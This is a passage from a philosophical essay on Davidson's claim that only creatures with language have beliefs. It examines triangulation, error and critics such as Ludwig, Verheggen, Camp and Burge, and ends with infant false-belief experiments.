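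The experiment also included 125 students, whose results show that someone can also have a concept without sorting well. Of the 62 who trained with the red patch, only 28 learned the task well enough to meet the experimenters' standard, which was lower than the one all four pigeons met after much longer training. But the students saw a question on the screen about whether each heart was normal or dysfunctional, so even those who sorted badly knew what they were trying to judge. A student who did no better than chance could wonder whether her last answer was wrong. On Davidson's view, she was classifying hearts, though often incorrectly, while we have no reason to say that the pigeons were classifying hearts.

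### Concepts, judgment and truth

Davidson held that having a concept, entertaining propositions, making judgments and grasping the concept of truth are equivalent, so a creature with one of these abilities has all four. He argued that to have the concept of a tree, a creature must be able to judge that something is a tree, or at least wonder whether it is. Judging and wondering both involve a proposition. To entertain a proposition, one must know what it would be for that proposition to be true, since otherwise nothing would settle which proposition it was. Davidson said this knowledge requires the concept of truth, which includes the idea that a proposition may be true or false whatever one believes. Conversely, anyone who has the concept of truth has at least one concept and can use it in judgments.

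The doubtful step is from knowing what would make a proposition true to having the concept of truth. A child who knows what it would be for a biscuit to be in the tin knows what would make "There is a biscuit in the tin" true, but to know this she seems to need only the concepts of a biscuit, a tin and being inside something. Davidson would answer that if she had no idea that she could be wrong about the biscuit, she would be reacting to the tin and not judging anything about it. He said the same about the octopus, so the chain of equivalences depends on the argument about error and cannot support it.

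In 2001 Davidson added a requirement about the structure of language. A concept applies to indefinitely many things, and he asked how much a language must contain before we have to treat its words as standing for things. Suppose a language has three names, "Ann", "Bob" and "Cleo", two predicates, "sleeps" and "barks", and the words "not", "and" and "or". It has infinitely many sentences, because speakers can keep joining sentences with "and". But only six consist of just a name and a predicate, and an interpreter could list what makes each of those six true, as if "Ann sleeps" were a single word. Simple rules for "not", "and" and "or" would cover all the other sentences, so the interpreter would never need to say that "Ann" refers to anyone.

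The word "something" changes this. In "Something barks and it is brown", the word "it" refers back to whatever barks, which may have no name. To say what makes the sentence true, the interpreter has to say that at least one object both barks and is brown. Davidson concluded that thought requires the structure that quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some", provide. He reasoned that a creature without the concept of an object lacks even the beginnings of a framework for thought, however good it is at telling objects apart. He was inclined to add concepts for kinds of thing, places, times, changes, and causes and effects. He thought there was good reason to suppose that no other animal, and certainly no machine, had all this. His remark about machines applied to those that existed in 2001.

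Davidson's small language leaves out words such as "this". A creature that could point at one new thing after another and say "This is a V" would seem to be talking about objects, even without words for "all" and "some". Davidson could answer that its sentence might mean only "V here", which, like "It's raining here", need not be about an object. He also conceded in a footnote that there may be evidence that someone understands sentences they have never heard. If a creature had learned "Ann sleeps" and "Bob barks" and then understood "Ann barks" without training, that would be a reason to treat the two words as separate parts, even in a language without quantifiers.

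Davidson admitted that his demanding requirements might describe only human thought. He said the important question was whether other animals have any concepts, not whether their concepts are simpler than ours. He used the example of the octopus to answer it, so his case against animals having concepts depends less on quantifiers than on the idea of error.

### Is this only a definition?

Davidson said openly that he was reserving the word "concept" for one use, so a critic may suspect that he excluded animals by definition. Michael Ayers, in *Sense Experience, Concepts and Content*, points out that philosophers use "concept" in different ways, usually in connection with judgment and reasoning, and that all three words may be ambiguous in the same way. If so, a dog might have concepts in a looser sense and make judgments in an equally loose sense, and Davidson's equivalences would not rule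 this out.

Psychologists also define "concept" differently from Davidson. Pusch and her colleagues use "category" for a group of things that look alike, and "concept" for a group whose members need not share any visible feature, such as pairs of pictures that are the same as each other. By that definition, pigeons have some concepts, because after training with enough pairs, they can tell "same" from "different" in pictures they have never seen.

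In *To Cognize is to Categorize*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2005) defines categorising in a way that does not allow for Davidson's distinction. He holds that all our categories consist in ways of behaving differently towards different kinds of things, whether we eat them, flee from them or describe them as prime numbers. Sand also behaves differently when the wind changes, but it does not categorise, because it does not adapt. On his definition, something categorises if it can sense and act, and if feedback has led it to give the same response to the same kind of input. A pigeon that learns to peck one key for black circles and another for white ones already categorises in a primitive way.

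Harnad uses the word "discrimination" more narrowly than Davidson did, for telling two things apart when we see them together or in quick succession. Identifying a thing by itself is categorising, which is much harder. People can notice very small differences between two lines side by side, but they can sort single lines into only about seven lengths without many mistakes. A pigeon that pecks at a single slide is therefore categorising in Harnad's terms, though Davidson would call it discriminating.

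The two accounts differ most over error. Harnad says that a response is wrong if it has the consequences of doing the wrong thing, such as getting no food. This gives him an answer to the problem of the octopus. He points out that one can sort the same newborn chicks by sex, by species or in countless other ways, and that feedback determines which way is correct on a given occasion. The octopus's rule would then be the one it is rewarded for following.

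The heart experiment shows the trouble with this answer. In training, the rewards fitted the rule about hearts and the rule about the red patch equally well. When the experimenters first removed the patch, they rewarded the birds whichever button the birds chose, so as not to teach them anything new. Every choice had the same consequence, but the experimenters still scored many choices as errors because they were comparing them with the hearts. In the 1976 experiment, too, a bird sometimes pecked at a picture of a tree and got no food before the slide changed, but the picture still showed a tree. Harnad could say that feedback sets the standard only in the long run, but if a trainer had misread the pictures, the rewards could fail to match the facts for ever.

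So Davidson did more than choose a definition. What is useful to a creature can differ from what is true, whichever we connect with the word "concept", and a creature guided only by what is useful need not have any idea of what is true. His definition guarantees that a creature without the idea of error has no concepts, but not that it has no beliefs in any reasonable sense. To show that it has no beliefs, he needed the disputed argument that a judgment must be correct or incorrect by a standard that the creature making it understands.

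Davidson's definition also avoids a result that Harnad has to accept. According to *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings* (2013), bees can learn the same distinction as the pigeons, so they too have the category if learning to respond differently is enough. Harnad also counts evolution as a kind of feedback, which is how he explains inborn colour categories, so the hummingbird's preference for red qualifies as well. He may not mind, since he thinks all other categories begin with ones like these. In his view, language lets people acquire new categories more quickly, by hearing about them, but the words must rest on categories that somebody learned by trial and error. Davidson thought there were no concepts before language for the words to rest on.

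Davidson then had to explain how any creature could acquire a standard that differs from its own dispositions and from what its trainers reward. He thought that only other individuals could supply one. He began with a case in which two individuals watch the same lion and one reacts as if it were a gazelle.

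## How two creatures and a shared object might give rise to the idea of error, 1982–2001

A surveyor can find how far away a tree is without walking to it. She stands at one end of a 100-metre line and finds that her line of sight to the tree is at a right angle to it. She then walks to the other end, where her line of sight to the tree is at 45 degrees to the line. The tree must be 100 metres from where she first stood. She could have learned only the tree's direction from either end alone.

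In *Rational Animals*, Davidson could not prove that communication is the only route to the idea of objective truth, so he offered an analogy with surveyors' triangulation. If he were bolted to the earth, he might deal successfully with the things around him, but he would know only the direction of many of them and could give no content to the question of where they were. He thought a creature without language is in a similar position with regard to truth. It responds to things but can give no content to the question of whether they are as it takes them to be. To do that, it needs a second creature that deals with the same things and a language to connect the two, as a measured line connects a surveyor's two positions.

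An obvious weakness of the analogy is that the surveyor works alone. Davidson said that he could triangulate once he was free to move. Perhaps a single creature could also compare how things seem to it at different times. In his later essays, Davidson tried to replace the analogy with an argument. He began to use "triangulation" for an actual situation in which two creatures respond to a shared object and to each other's responses to it. He thought this was needed both to settle what a thought is about and to make it possible for the thought to be wrong.

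### Which cause a thought is about

A dog that hears a bell before every meal will soon salivate when the bell rings. We say that it is responding to the bell, though as Davidson pointed out in *The Second Person* (1992), it would respond the same way if something else made the air near its ears vibrate as the bell does, or if the right nerves fired without any sound. The firing of the nerves even seems a better candidate for the stimulus, since it always produces the response, while many things can stop the sound of the bell from reaching the dog. The same is true of a child who has learned to say "table" when she sees one. We need a reason to think that she is responding to tables and not to patterns of light in her eyes.

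Davidson answered that we group things together too. The child responds alike to different tables, we find the tables alike, and we find her responses alike. If we trace the causes of her response outwards from her, and the causes of ours outwards from us, the two lines meet at the table, which we share with her, unlike her nerve activity or the light that enters her eyes.

Davidson thought that if a creature has always been alone, there is no fact about whether it is responding to distant things or to events on its skin, so a second creature does more than help us find out what the first is responding to. "The solipsist's world can be any size," he wrote. In *The Emergence of Thought* (1997), he added that causes are ambiguous in width as well as in distance. Even if a belief is about something in the field and not in the eye, we still have to say whether the relevant cause is, for example,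 the cow, its colour, or the cow together with the grass.

The American philosopher Tyler Burge had a simpler proposal, which did not need a second creature. He held that a perceptual belief is about its normal cause, so if lions normally cause the belief that a lion is present, the belief is about lions. Davidson had long held a similar view. According to a footnote in *Externalisms*, a 1996 talk, he had once said that the content of a simple sentence was the common cause of one speaker's uses of it, until Quine asked him which cause he meant. Davidson now asked Burge the same question, because light from the lion, activity in the optic nerve and, much further back, the Big Bang also normally cause the belief.

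*What Thought Requires* reports Burge's reply that we can describe the relevant nerve patterns only as the ones that lions produce. Davidson answered that this is because we happen to have a concept of lions and no single concept for those patterns. Nature does not depend on which concepts we have, he argued, and we cannot use our own concepts to explain how a creature comes to have any. He also complained that Burge had no serious account of error, and so could not say why it is a mistake to respond to a fake cow as if it were real.

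Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, objected that two creatures' responses also have many causes in common. If two people watching the news on television exclaim at the same moment, the picture on the screen caused both exclamations, but so did the signal, the studio, and the events abroad that the programme is about. Similarly, when two people look at a cow, the cow and whatever produced it are both shared causes of their responses.

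Davidson's rule in 2001 was to choose the nearest cause the two creatures share. This excludes the cow's parents, but it gives the wrong result for television, since people who exclaim at news of an earthquake are not talking about the screen. Davidson could reply that television is a late and complicated case, which people understand only because they first learned words for things in plain view. For cows and lions, the rule selects a cause at a reasonable distance.

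The rule does not help with width, because the object the two people share is at once a cow, an animal and a brown thing. Davidson thought the relevant feature is the one that typically causes similar responses, and that responses are similar if other creatures find them so. Ludwig replied that we can classify the responses of two creatures in as many ways as those of one. If we choose the classification that seems natural to us, we are relying on human psychology, and a creature that tracks magnetic fields might find quite different things alike. Davidson wanted to rely on how one participant classifies the other's responses, not on how an outside observer does. But the first participant's own responses can be classified in just as many ways, so it is hard to see how they could settle which classification is right.

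### The lion and the gazelle

The lion story in *What Thought Requires* is meant to accomplish the second task, making room for error. Two individuals, A and B, see a lion, and each hides behind a tree. Each can also see the other hide. If this happens often enough, each comes to treat the other's hiding as a sign of a lion. When B hides and A has seen no lion, A hides too, just as the dog salivates at the bell. A now has two ways of detecting lions, his own eyes and B's behaviour, and they usually agree.

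One day they both see the same lion, but a tree partly hides it from B, and B reacts as he normally does to a gazelle, perhaps by creeping towards it. A hides. B now sees A doing what A does when there is a lion, while B himself is responding to the animal as a gazelle, so two signs that usually go together do not match this time.

If B were alone, his reaction would be just one more response, like that of the octopus that treats a V as a W. With A there, we can contrast the many cases in which they respond together with the case in which they do not. Davidson thought A and B must be able to detect this contrast themselves. In *Externalisms*, he imagined watching a lioness stalk a gazelle. If a second lioness joins in and one turns the wrong way, he can say she has made a mistake, but this is still his judgment. It is different if the lionesses are cornering the gazelle together, because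 each is then watching the other as well as the gazelle. He claimed that thought is impossible without a triangle of this kind.

Davidson said that the story about the lion does not explain how A or B could have a concept or the idea of error, and that it shows only the sort of conditions in which the idea could arise. We know B is wrong because Davidson told us that the animal is a lion. Nothing A and B do shows which of them is right, since they would have diverged in the same way if the animal had been a gazelle and A had taken it for a lion. Neither needs to think that anyone is wrong. B may see A hide and then hide too, replacing one response with another, as the clerk replaced one figure in the ledger with another.

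Davidson held that many animals are in such triangles without having any thoughts. Fish in a school turn when their neighbours turn. Some monkeys make different calls for eagles, snakes and lions, and monkeys that have not seen the predator hide, climb or run, depending on the call. Davidson also described an African bird that likes honey but cannot break into a hive. It leads people to the hive, flies back to redirect them if they stray, and eats its share once they have opened the hive. The bird corrects people's movements, but Davidson saw no reason to think it has any idea that an intention can fail or a belief can be false.

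Davidson said that the fish and the bird lack language. He called this answer unhelpful, because any creature that has language can already think. He did not expect a better one, since he thought we cannot explain thought in terms of anything simpler. When a learner and her teacher respond differently, the difference leaves room for the idea of error, but he thought that how the learner acquires the idea is "probably beyond our powers to tell."

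### Kripke's community

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke had also explained error by comparing a speaker with other people. He attributed the view to Wittgenstein without clearly endorsing it. As Davidson described it, a learner makes a mistake if she does not apply a word as her teacher would. On this view, a pupil who is told to keep adding 2 and writes 1004 after 1000 has gone wrong because the rest of us would write 1002.

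Davidson agreed that there is no error without other people, but he did not think that differing from them is enough for error. Suppose a girl sees a bull and says "That's a cow." She may be misapplying the concept of a cow, or correctly applying a different concept that covers both cows and bulls. Her teacher would disagree with her in either case, so Kripke's account gives no way to distinguish the two cases. Davidson also objected that Kripke mostly used examples from arithmetic, in which there is no object for the teacher and the learner to look at together. He also repeated a question from the philosopher Warren Goldfarb: if we cannot say when one speaker is going on as before, how can we say when two speakers are going on in the same way?

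Davidson also did not think that speakers have to use words as others do. If one of the last two people in the world spoke Sherpa and the other spoke English, they could learn to understand each other without either adopting the other's language. His mother kept a record of how he talked when he was three. Nobody else in the family talked that way, but she understood him. In *The Second Person*, he argued that a speaker's standard is her own intention to be understood in a certain way. She usually talks as her listeners do because this is the easiest way to be understood.

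To find out what the girl means by "cow", we have to look at what else she says. If she has learned the word "udder", we can see whether she applies it to cows but not to bulls, and whether she treats an udder as evidence that something is a cow. Davidson thought the most important step comes when she learns to explain her mistakes. A person who can say "I thought it was an oasis" understands the difference between how things look and how they are. If the girl says "I thought it was a cow", she had mistaken one animal for the other, rather than using "cow" as a word for both.

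This is a good answer for people who can talk. But Davidson's complaint against Kripke also applies to the lion story. B may have mistaken a lion for a gazelle, or he may just be disposed to treat half-hidden lions as he treats gazelles. Davidson conceded that his triangle does not show where the standard lies when two creatures differ, but added that Kripke's account doesn't either. He thought it was enough to explain how there could be a standard at all. Goldfarb's question is also a problem for Davidson, who relies on one lioness finding another's responses similar. Without language, the triangle is no better than Kripke's community at distinguishing a misapplied concept from a different one.

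The two accounts may be closer than Davidson thought. Miller (2020), in *Verheggen on Davidson and Kripke on Rule-Following and Meaning*, points out that Kripke did not claim that a community makes it a fact that Smith means blue by "blue". Kripke's sceptical solution gives up the search for such facts and describes when people are entitled to say that Smith means blue. Miller argues that they could also be entitled to say that Smith means rectangular by "blue", if he uses the word as they would use it to mean rectangular. Smith would then need other people but would not need to share their meanings, and Davidson held much the same view.

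Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, found this suggestion reasonable, though she saw little evidence for it in Kripke's text. She objected that Kripke treats agreement between speakers as a brute fact, whereas Davidson at least describes how people reach it through their dealings with things they can all perceive.

### One person at two times

Ludwig objects that a person can have a use for the concept of error without anyone else's help, much as a surveyor can work alone. In his example, a woman sees what she takes to be a man on a hillside and walks towards him. Two minutes later, she sees only a small, withered tree in the same place. She knows that men do not turn into trees, so she cannot keep all her beliefs. Ludwig grants that she could revise them without thinking about belief. But if she has the concept of a false belief, she can use it to make sense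 of her two views of the hillside by supposing that she was wrong.

Verheggen tried to answer this objection in *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), a book she wrote with Robert Myers. Most commentators had treated the argument about causes and the argument about error separately, but she combined them. She thought animals without language could settle the distance of a cause by triangulating, but not its width. To settle the width, a thinker must herself treat some causes as alike and others as different. The thinker must therefore distinguish between what seems alike to her and what is alike, which requires the idea of objective truth.

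Verheggen then argued that someone who has always been alone could not draw this distinction. Suppose such a woman often picks blackberries from a certain bush and one day finds none. She may conclude that an animal has stripped the bush, or that she took a wrong turn and reached a different one. Whichever she decides will seem right to her, and nobody can tell her otherwise. If two people are picking together and disagree about the bush, neither can settle the question just by insisting. Verheggen concluded that only people who have talked with others can have the idea of objective truth, and that without this idea their thoughts would have no definite content. If Verheggen is right, a woman who had always been alone could not have had the thought that there was a man on the hillside.

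Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, replied that wrong decisions have consequences. If the woman wrongly decides that this is a different bush, she may spend the afternoon looking for the old one. He also pointed out that the two pickers can disagree only if they already have thoughts and the idea of error. If we assume that they have these, we need a reason not to assume that she does too.

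Verheggen answered that she does begin by granting the woman thoughts. She then argues that the woman could not have the idea of objective truth, and concludes that the woman had no thoughts. This problem does not arise if we grant thoughts to the two pickers, because they can settle their disputes in a way that does not depend on what either of them says.

This answer depends on an important difference between disagreeing with a companion and finding an empty bush. The two differ somewhat, since a companion can say "You're wrong" and give reasons. But two people can agree and both be wrong. They might then discover their mistake by noticing a rock they remember beside the old bush, and a person on her own could notice the rock too. The example shows that conversation is a good way to learn that one can be wrong, but not that it is the only way.

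Ludwig also tried to test directly whether a second creature makes a difference. In his thought experiment, sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island turn by a fluke into Robin, an exact physical duplicate of a living person. She seems to search for food, grumbles in what sounds like English about an empty blackberry bush, and arranges stones to spell "HELP". Suppose that her behaviour fits wildly different interpretations, so that nothing settles what she thinks. Friday, a duplicate of her original's best friend, then appears on the other side of the island, and until they meet his behaviour is equally open to interpretation. Ludwig argued that if we choose a strange interpretation of Robin and a matching one of Friday, the two interpretations should still fit together after the pair meet and start to argue about blackberries. He concluded that if Robin's behaviour does not settle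 what she thinks when she is alone, adding Friday does not help.

If Robin's behaviour does settle it, a creature can think without ever having talked to anyone. Davidson could still say that a thinker must be able to speak and interpret others, but not that it must have done so.

Verheggen thought that Ludwig misunderstood the project by looking at Robin and Friday from the outside. In her view, nobody could work out what they meant without talking to them. She also complained that he gave Robin what looks like fluent English without explaining how Robin could have acquired a language. Davidson would have agreed, since he held that Swampman, having no history, had no thoughts. But if Robin's lack of a history is the problem, Friday has the same problem, and Ludwig's question about what a second creature adds remains unanswered.

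### Whether triangulation requires thought

*Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* also faces the charge of circularity. Davidson held that thought and language require the idea of objective truth, and vice versa. Verheggen accepted the circle but called it "rich and complex", because it also includes fixed meanings and conversation about shared objects. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies that the argument is lost if the circle includes too much.

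Circularity is harmless if Davidson was only repeating that these abilities depend on one another, but it is a more serious problem if he meant triangulation to explain how the idea of error arises. Creatures such as fish can triangulate without thinking, but this does not give them the idea of error. People who discuss a lion have the idea, but they could not discuss the lion unless they could already think.

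Ludwig found another circularity in Davidson's argument, which assumes that publicly observable facts settle what a creature thinks. Davidson could infer that thought is public from the public nature of language only if thought requires language, which is what he was trying to prove. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* likewise concludes that Davidson began with a view of the mind that nothing in his work supports. Verheggen admitted that she could find no argument in Davidson's writings for the assumption that anything settles the content of thoughts. She thought it better to keep asking what settles it than to accept that thoughts simply have the content they have.

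The review also mentions work by Joëlle Proust (1999) on animals that correct their own perceptual errors by recalibrating the information from their senses. Such an animal reconciles conflicting information about the world, apparently without help from another animal. Verheggen replies that it still does not classify things under one aspect rather than another, so it has no concepts. The reviewer objects that Davidson argued from what thought must be like and did not address psychologists' findings on perception and concept formation.

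## Proposals for a middle ground between discrimination and belief, 1997–2022

In Davidson's view, infants can tell things apart before they have any beliefs about them. In *The Emergence of Thought* (1997), he asked how we could describe what happens between these two stages, and he doubted that we can. Before a child talks, we can describe her in neurological terms or list her movements and sounds. A few years later, we can say what she believes and wants. Davidson thought we have no vocabulary for describing a half-formed mind, and that there might be a deep reason we could never have such a vocabulary.

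Davidson's reason was holism. If a belief needs other beliefs, and beliefs and desires need each other, a child cannot acquire them one at a time. We could in principle describe every stage of her development in physical terms, but Davidson held that physical descriptions do not map onto mental ones, so this would not explain how she came to think. Her first words do little to explain this either. We could train a mouse with the right vocal cords to say "cheese", but it would mean nothing by it. Infants first utter words in the same way, Davidson wrote, and would never learn a language if they did not.

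Even so, Davidson thought some creatures are partway to thought. In 1995 he had written that a creature can meet some of the conditions for thought without having fully developed thought. Fish that respond to each other and to a shared world meet one of these conditions. But being partway to thought need not mean having a lesser kind of belief. A learner who has passed her theory test but not her road test is partway to a driving licence, but she does not hold a lesser kind of licence. Davidson's critics think that some animals do have a lesser kind of belief.

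Davidson suggested one way to rank the stages, taken from the theory of measurement. The numbers on footballers' shirts only distinguish the players. The numbers on the Mohs scale of hardness also give an order, but any ten rising numbers would do as well. Temperatures in Fahrenheit let us compare differences, though it makes no sense to say that one day is twice as warm as another. With weights, only the unit is arbitrary, so one stone can be twice as heavy as another. The more ways there are to assign the numbers without losing information, the less information they carry. Davidson proposed ranking languages by how many ways we could match their sentences with ours and still capture everything their speakers convey. A language without "some" and "all" ranks low on this measure, but he thought we need not be dogmatic about where thought begins.

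This ranks languages, so it gives no place to a creature without one, but it suggests another way to think about Malcolm's dog. Davidson doubted that the dog has a belief because several different reports of it seem to fit equally well. We might conclude instead that our sentences give us less information about a dog than about a person, just as numbers give us less information about hardness than about weight. Minerals have hardness even though the Mohs numbers are partly arbitrary. Davidson could reply that shirt numbers are also a scale, one that records only sameness and difference, and that this is all we need to describe discrimination. His critics therefore have to identify something animals do that requires a richer description.

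### Glock on simple thoughts

Hans-Johann Glock, who accepted much of what Davidson said about opacity and holism, argued in 2000 that animals have thoughts of a simple kind. Couto (2019), in *(Re-)Interpretando "Thought & Talk"*, describes these as thoughts that a creature can express in behaviour other than speech. Glock's position lies between the view that creatures without language have no thoughts and the view that their thoughts differ from ours only in degree, because they perceive the world differently.

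Wittgenstein had asked whether a dog that believes its master is at the door could also believe that he will come the day after tomorrow. The dog can show that it expects him now by running to the door. It is hard to think of anything it could do on Monday to show that it expects him on Wednesday and not on Thursday. By Glock's standard, we may attribute the first belief to it but not the second. We may also attribute a belief to Malcolm's dog, since it would presumably have searched under the porch if it had seen the cat run there.

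Glock's position is awkward for Davidson because Glock shares his assumption that thoughts are open to observers. If a creature can have only thoughts that its behaviour could show, then the behaviour it is capable of limits what it can think, but it doesn't follow that a creature without language can't think at all.

Davidson could question the word "express". A frown expresses annoyance only if the person is annoyed, and a sunflower expresses nothing by turning. We would have to know that the dog has a belief before we could say that its barking expresses one. Glock could answer that a dog is much more flexible than a sunflower. The same belief about the cat might lead the dog to bark, circle the trunk or lie down and wait, and the dog would probably leave the tree if the cat appeared on the lawn. This is a good answer, but it makes flexibility the test without settling what sort of flexibility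 is enough.

### Camp on recombination

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp proposed a more exact test in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009). In her view, a creature has concepts if it can recombine its representations in many ways and can do so when the things they represent are absent. The first condition resembles one Gareth Evans had placed on thought. Someone who can think that the cat is in the oak and that the ball is under the porch should also be able to think that the cat is under the porch.

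The second condition excludes creatures that can represent things only in response to what they encounter. A honeybee's dance can combine many directions with many distances, but the bee is reporting a place it has visited. If it cannot also consider places while deciding what to do, it fails Camp's test. The case for chimpanzees is stronger, because some of them pick a stem, strip off its leaves and carry it to a termite mound that they cannot yet see. A natural explanation is that the chimpanzee represents the mound and what the stem will do there, although only the stem is in front of it.

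Davidson himself had come close to proposing this test. He wanted evidence that a creature could grasp the parts of a thought separately and combine them before he would credit it with the belief that the sun is shining. If that ability would count as evidence of belief, an animal's ability to recombine what it represents should also count, at least to some extent.

Davidson's best reply to Camp is that being able to recombine parts does not show that the parts are concepts. A navigation program can combine roads into a route that nobody has driven, without any of the roads in view. Davidson had already said that a creature could make a map of its world without having the idea that it was a map. Camp could answer that the program has no goals of its own, which was also one of Davidson's reasons for denying that a computer plays chess. A chimpanzee does want termites, along with other things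 that compete with them, so this difference favours Camp.

Davidson also holds that having a concept requires the idea of error. If the stem turns out to be too thick for the hole, the chimpanzee may drop it and fetch a thinner one. Like the clerk with the ledger, it need not think that anything was wrong. So Davidson can hold that the chimpanzee has no concepts, but only if he is right about this requirement. Camp's test also casts doubt on his claim that we have no way to describe what lies between discrimination and thought. We can say which representations a creature can combine, and which of the things represented can be absent when it does so, without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

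### Burge on perceptual constancy

Tyler Burge, who had debated with Davidson which of its causes a perceptual belief is about, looked for the middle ground in perception. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he held that a creature can represent an objective world without having a concept of objectivity, or even beliefs. His main evidence was perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a feature as the same while its effect on the senses changes. When a friend walks away from us, her image on our retinas shrinks, but she does not seem to get smaller.

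An experimenter could test a fish for this ability. She first trains it to swim to the larger of two discs, 4 and 2 centimetres wide, placed at the same distance. She then moves the larger disc twice as far away, so that both discs cast images of about the same size on the fish's eye. If the fish still chooses the larger disc, it is not relying on image size alone. Burge thought that constancies are common among animals and that even some insects and spiders have them.

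In Burge's view, a creature with constancies perceives things beyond its body rather than just reacting to stimulation. It can also perceive them inaccurately, as when a fish sees a small disc nearby as a large one farther off. The fish does not need to know that its perception could be inaccurate. Burge thought Davidson had wrongly required a creature to understand what makes objective representation possible before it could represent anything objectively. But Burge did not regard perceptions as beliefs, and he denied that they have propositional content.

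Constancy also bears on Davidson's question of why a lone creature should be responding to a distant object and not to events at its senses. The fish's choice stays the same when the image changes and depends on the disc when the images match, so the disc seems a better candidate than the image. Davidson could reply that the fish must also receive signals about distance, so its nerve signals as a whole still differ between the two discs, and it might be responding to those. But a biologist explaining why the fish combines the signals as it does will have to mention the sizes of things in the water. This reason for choosing the disc doesn't depend on a second creature or on which concepts we happen to have. It doesn't settle whether the fish sees the disc as a disc, as something round or as possible food, so Davidson's problem about the width of causes remains.

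O'Madagain, in *Davidson and Husserl on the Social Origin of Our Concept of Objectivity*, defends Davidson against Farid Masrour's bolder claim, made in 2013, that experiences of constancy amount to a grasp of objectivity. O'Madagain replies that we have such experiences in dreams. A tree in a dream may seem to stay the same size as the dreamer walks towards it, and the dreamer could coherently suppose that both the tree and its changing appearance come from her own mind. This is a good objection to Masrour, but it does not affect Burge's view, because Burge never said that a creature with constancies grasps objectivity.

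O'Madagain finds a better candidate for the beginnings of that grasp in Edmund Husserl's *Cartesian Meditations*. Someone who looks at an apple expects it to have a far side, but this could be only an expectation about what she would experience if she walked round it. If she recognises that another person is looking at the far side now, however, she recognises an experience that is not hers, and she can no longer coherently suppose that the world consists only of her own experiences. This is a further step between perception and belief about beliefs. An animal that keeps track of what its rivals can see has perhaps taken it, though the animal might have learned only that it loses food when a rival is facing it.

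Davidson could accept much of what Burge said about the fish. He wrote in 2001 that animals see, hear and smell all sorts of things but do not perceive that anything is the case. The perceptions Burge attributed to the fish have no propositional content, so they do not give it beliefs in Davidson's sense. But they weaken his argument about the octopus, in which he allowed only two kinds of mistake, one by an observer's standard and one by a standard that the creature grasps. A fish that sees a disc as larger than it is gets the size wrong, whatever the experimenter rewards and whether or not the fish could recognise the error. To avoid this conclusion, Davidson would have to deny that the fish represents the disc's size at all, which is hard to do given the fish's size constancy.

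### Couto on whether Davidson denied that animals think

If Couto is right to read Davidson as a sceptic, these proposals target a claim he never made. Saying that Fido believes his owner is home may help us explain why Fido wags his tail, but on her reading it does not show whether Fido literally has the belief. In her 2019 article, Couto reads Davidson as accepting only that we can demonstrate no more than we can verify, not the stricter principle that we should believe only what we can verify.

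Several passages support her. In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson wrote that he had shown at best that, unless a creature speaks, we lack the evidence to justify fine distinctions among thoughts. In *Problems in the Explanation of Action* (1987), he described monkeys that cry out when they are in danger and said that we can explain this without attributing beliefs to them, but added that he was not arguing that they had none. Even his statement that speechless creatures "do not actually have propositional attitudes" is less definite than it looks, because it assumes that thought requires something only language supplies, and he knew he had not proved that.

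Other passages count against Couto's reading. She quotes a footnote to *Rational Animals* in which Davidson says that only men and women have anything enough like a language to justify attributing propositional thoughts to them, and she emphasises the word "justify". But just before this, in the same footnote, Davidson states the essay's thesis as "that only creatures with a language can think". He was more direct still in *The Emergence of Thought*, where he wrote that dogs "do not have beliefs, or any other propositional attitudes", and that monkeys' alarm calls cannot be due to beliefs. He had left that question open ten years earlier.

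Couto's reading also conflicts with Davidson's general view of the mind. A sceptic about animals has to allow that a dog might have thoughts nobody could ever discover. But Couto herself quotes a passage from *The Myth of the Subjective* (1988) in which Davidson says that if a creature has states we cannot discover by the methods we use to learn what people think, those states are not properly called mental. So if we could never confirm that a dog thinks, Davidson would have to conclude that it does not.

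In 2022 Couto tried to avoid this result by appealing to Davidson's view that an event is mental only in that we can describe it in mental terms. She inferred that Davidson could not have asked whether animals literally have beliefs, as if beliefs were objects in their heads. But if there is no further fact about whether the dog has beliefs, a sceptic has no such fact to be ignorant of.

Couto also considers whether Davidson's scepticism would extend to people. More than one interpretation fits what a dog does, but Davidson thought the same was true of everything a speaker says and does. If this prevents us from confirming that dogs think, it seems to prevent us from confirming that anyone does. Couto once hoped to answer that the uncertainty is greater without speech, but she now thinks a difference of degree is not enough. Instead, she answers that language introduces standards for judging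 whether a creature is acting for a reason. That would separate speakers from dogs, but it relies on Davidson's claim that only creatures with language can recognise their own errors, which he used to argue that other creatures have no beliefs. He admitted that he could not prove that animals without language do not think, but he believed it and did not leave the question open.

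## Experiments on belief and error in animals and infants since 2000

Davidson argues that animals without language have no beliefs, because belief requires the idea of error and the idea of error requires language. No experiment can directly refute the first claim, because however cleverly an animal behaves, Davidson can say that it has no beliefs unless it also has the idea of error. But the second claim would be false if we found a creature without language whose behaviour made sense only if it had that idea.

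Most of the psychologists who ran the relevant experiments wanted to know whether infants and animals can tell that someone else is mistaken, or that they themselves have forgotten something or had a bad reason for a choice. They were not testing Davidson's views. A sceptic can always ask whether the creature merely responded to a cue subtler than those pigeons use to sort photographs.

### Expecting someone else to be wrong

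In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported an experiment with 56 infants aged fifteen months. Each infant watched an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. In one condition, the toy then moved to a yellow box while the actor could not see it. The infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, than when she reached into the green one, so they seemed to expect her to make a mistake.

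This was unexpected because children usually cannot say where a mistaken person will look until they are about four. *Actions do not speak louder than words* describes this result as highly robust. If the infants understood that the actor had a false belief, they had the concept of belief before they could say much.

Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman replied that the infants might have been using a rule about behaviour, for example that people look for things where they last saw them. An infant using this rule would expect the actor to reach into the green box, even if the infant had no idea that she believed the toy was there. The infant would need to notice which way the actor was facing and when, which is harder than telling green from red, but it would still be responding to a cue.

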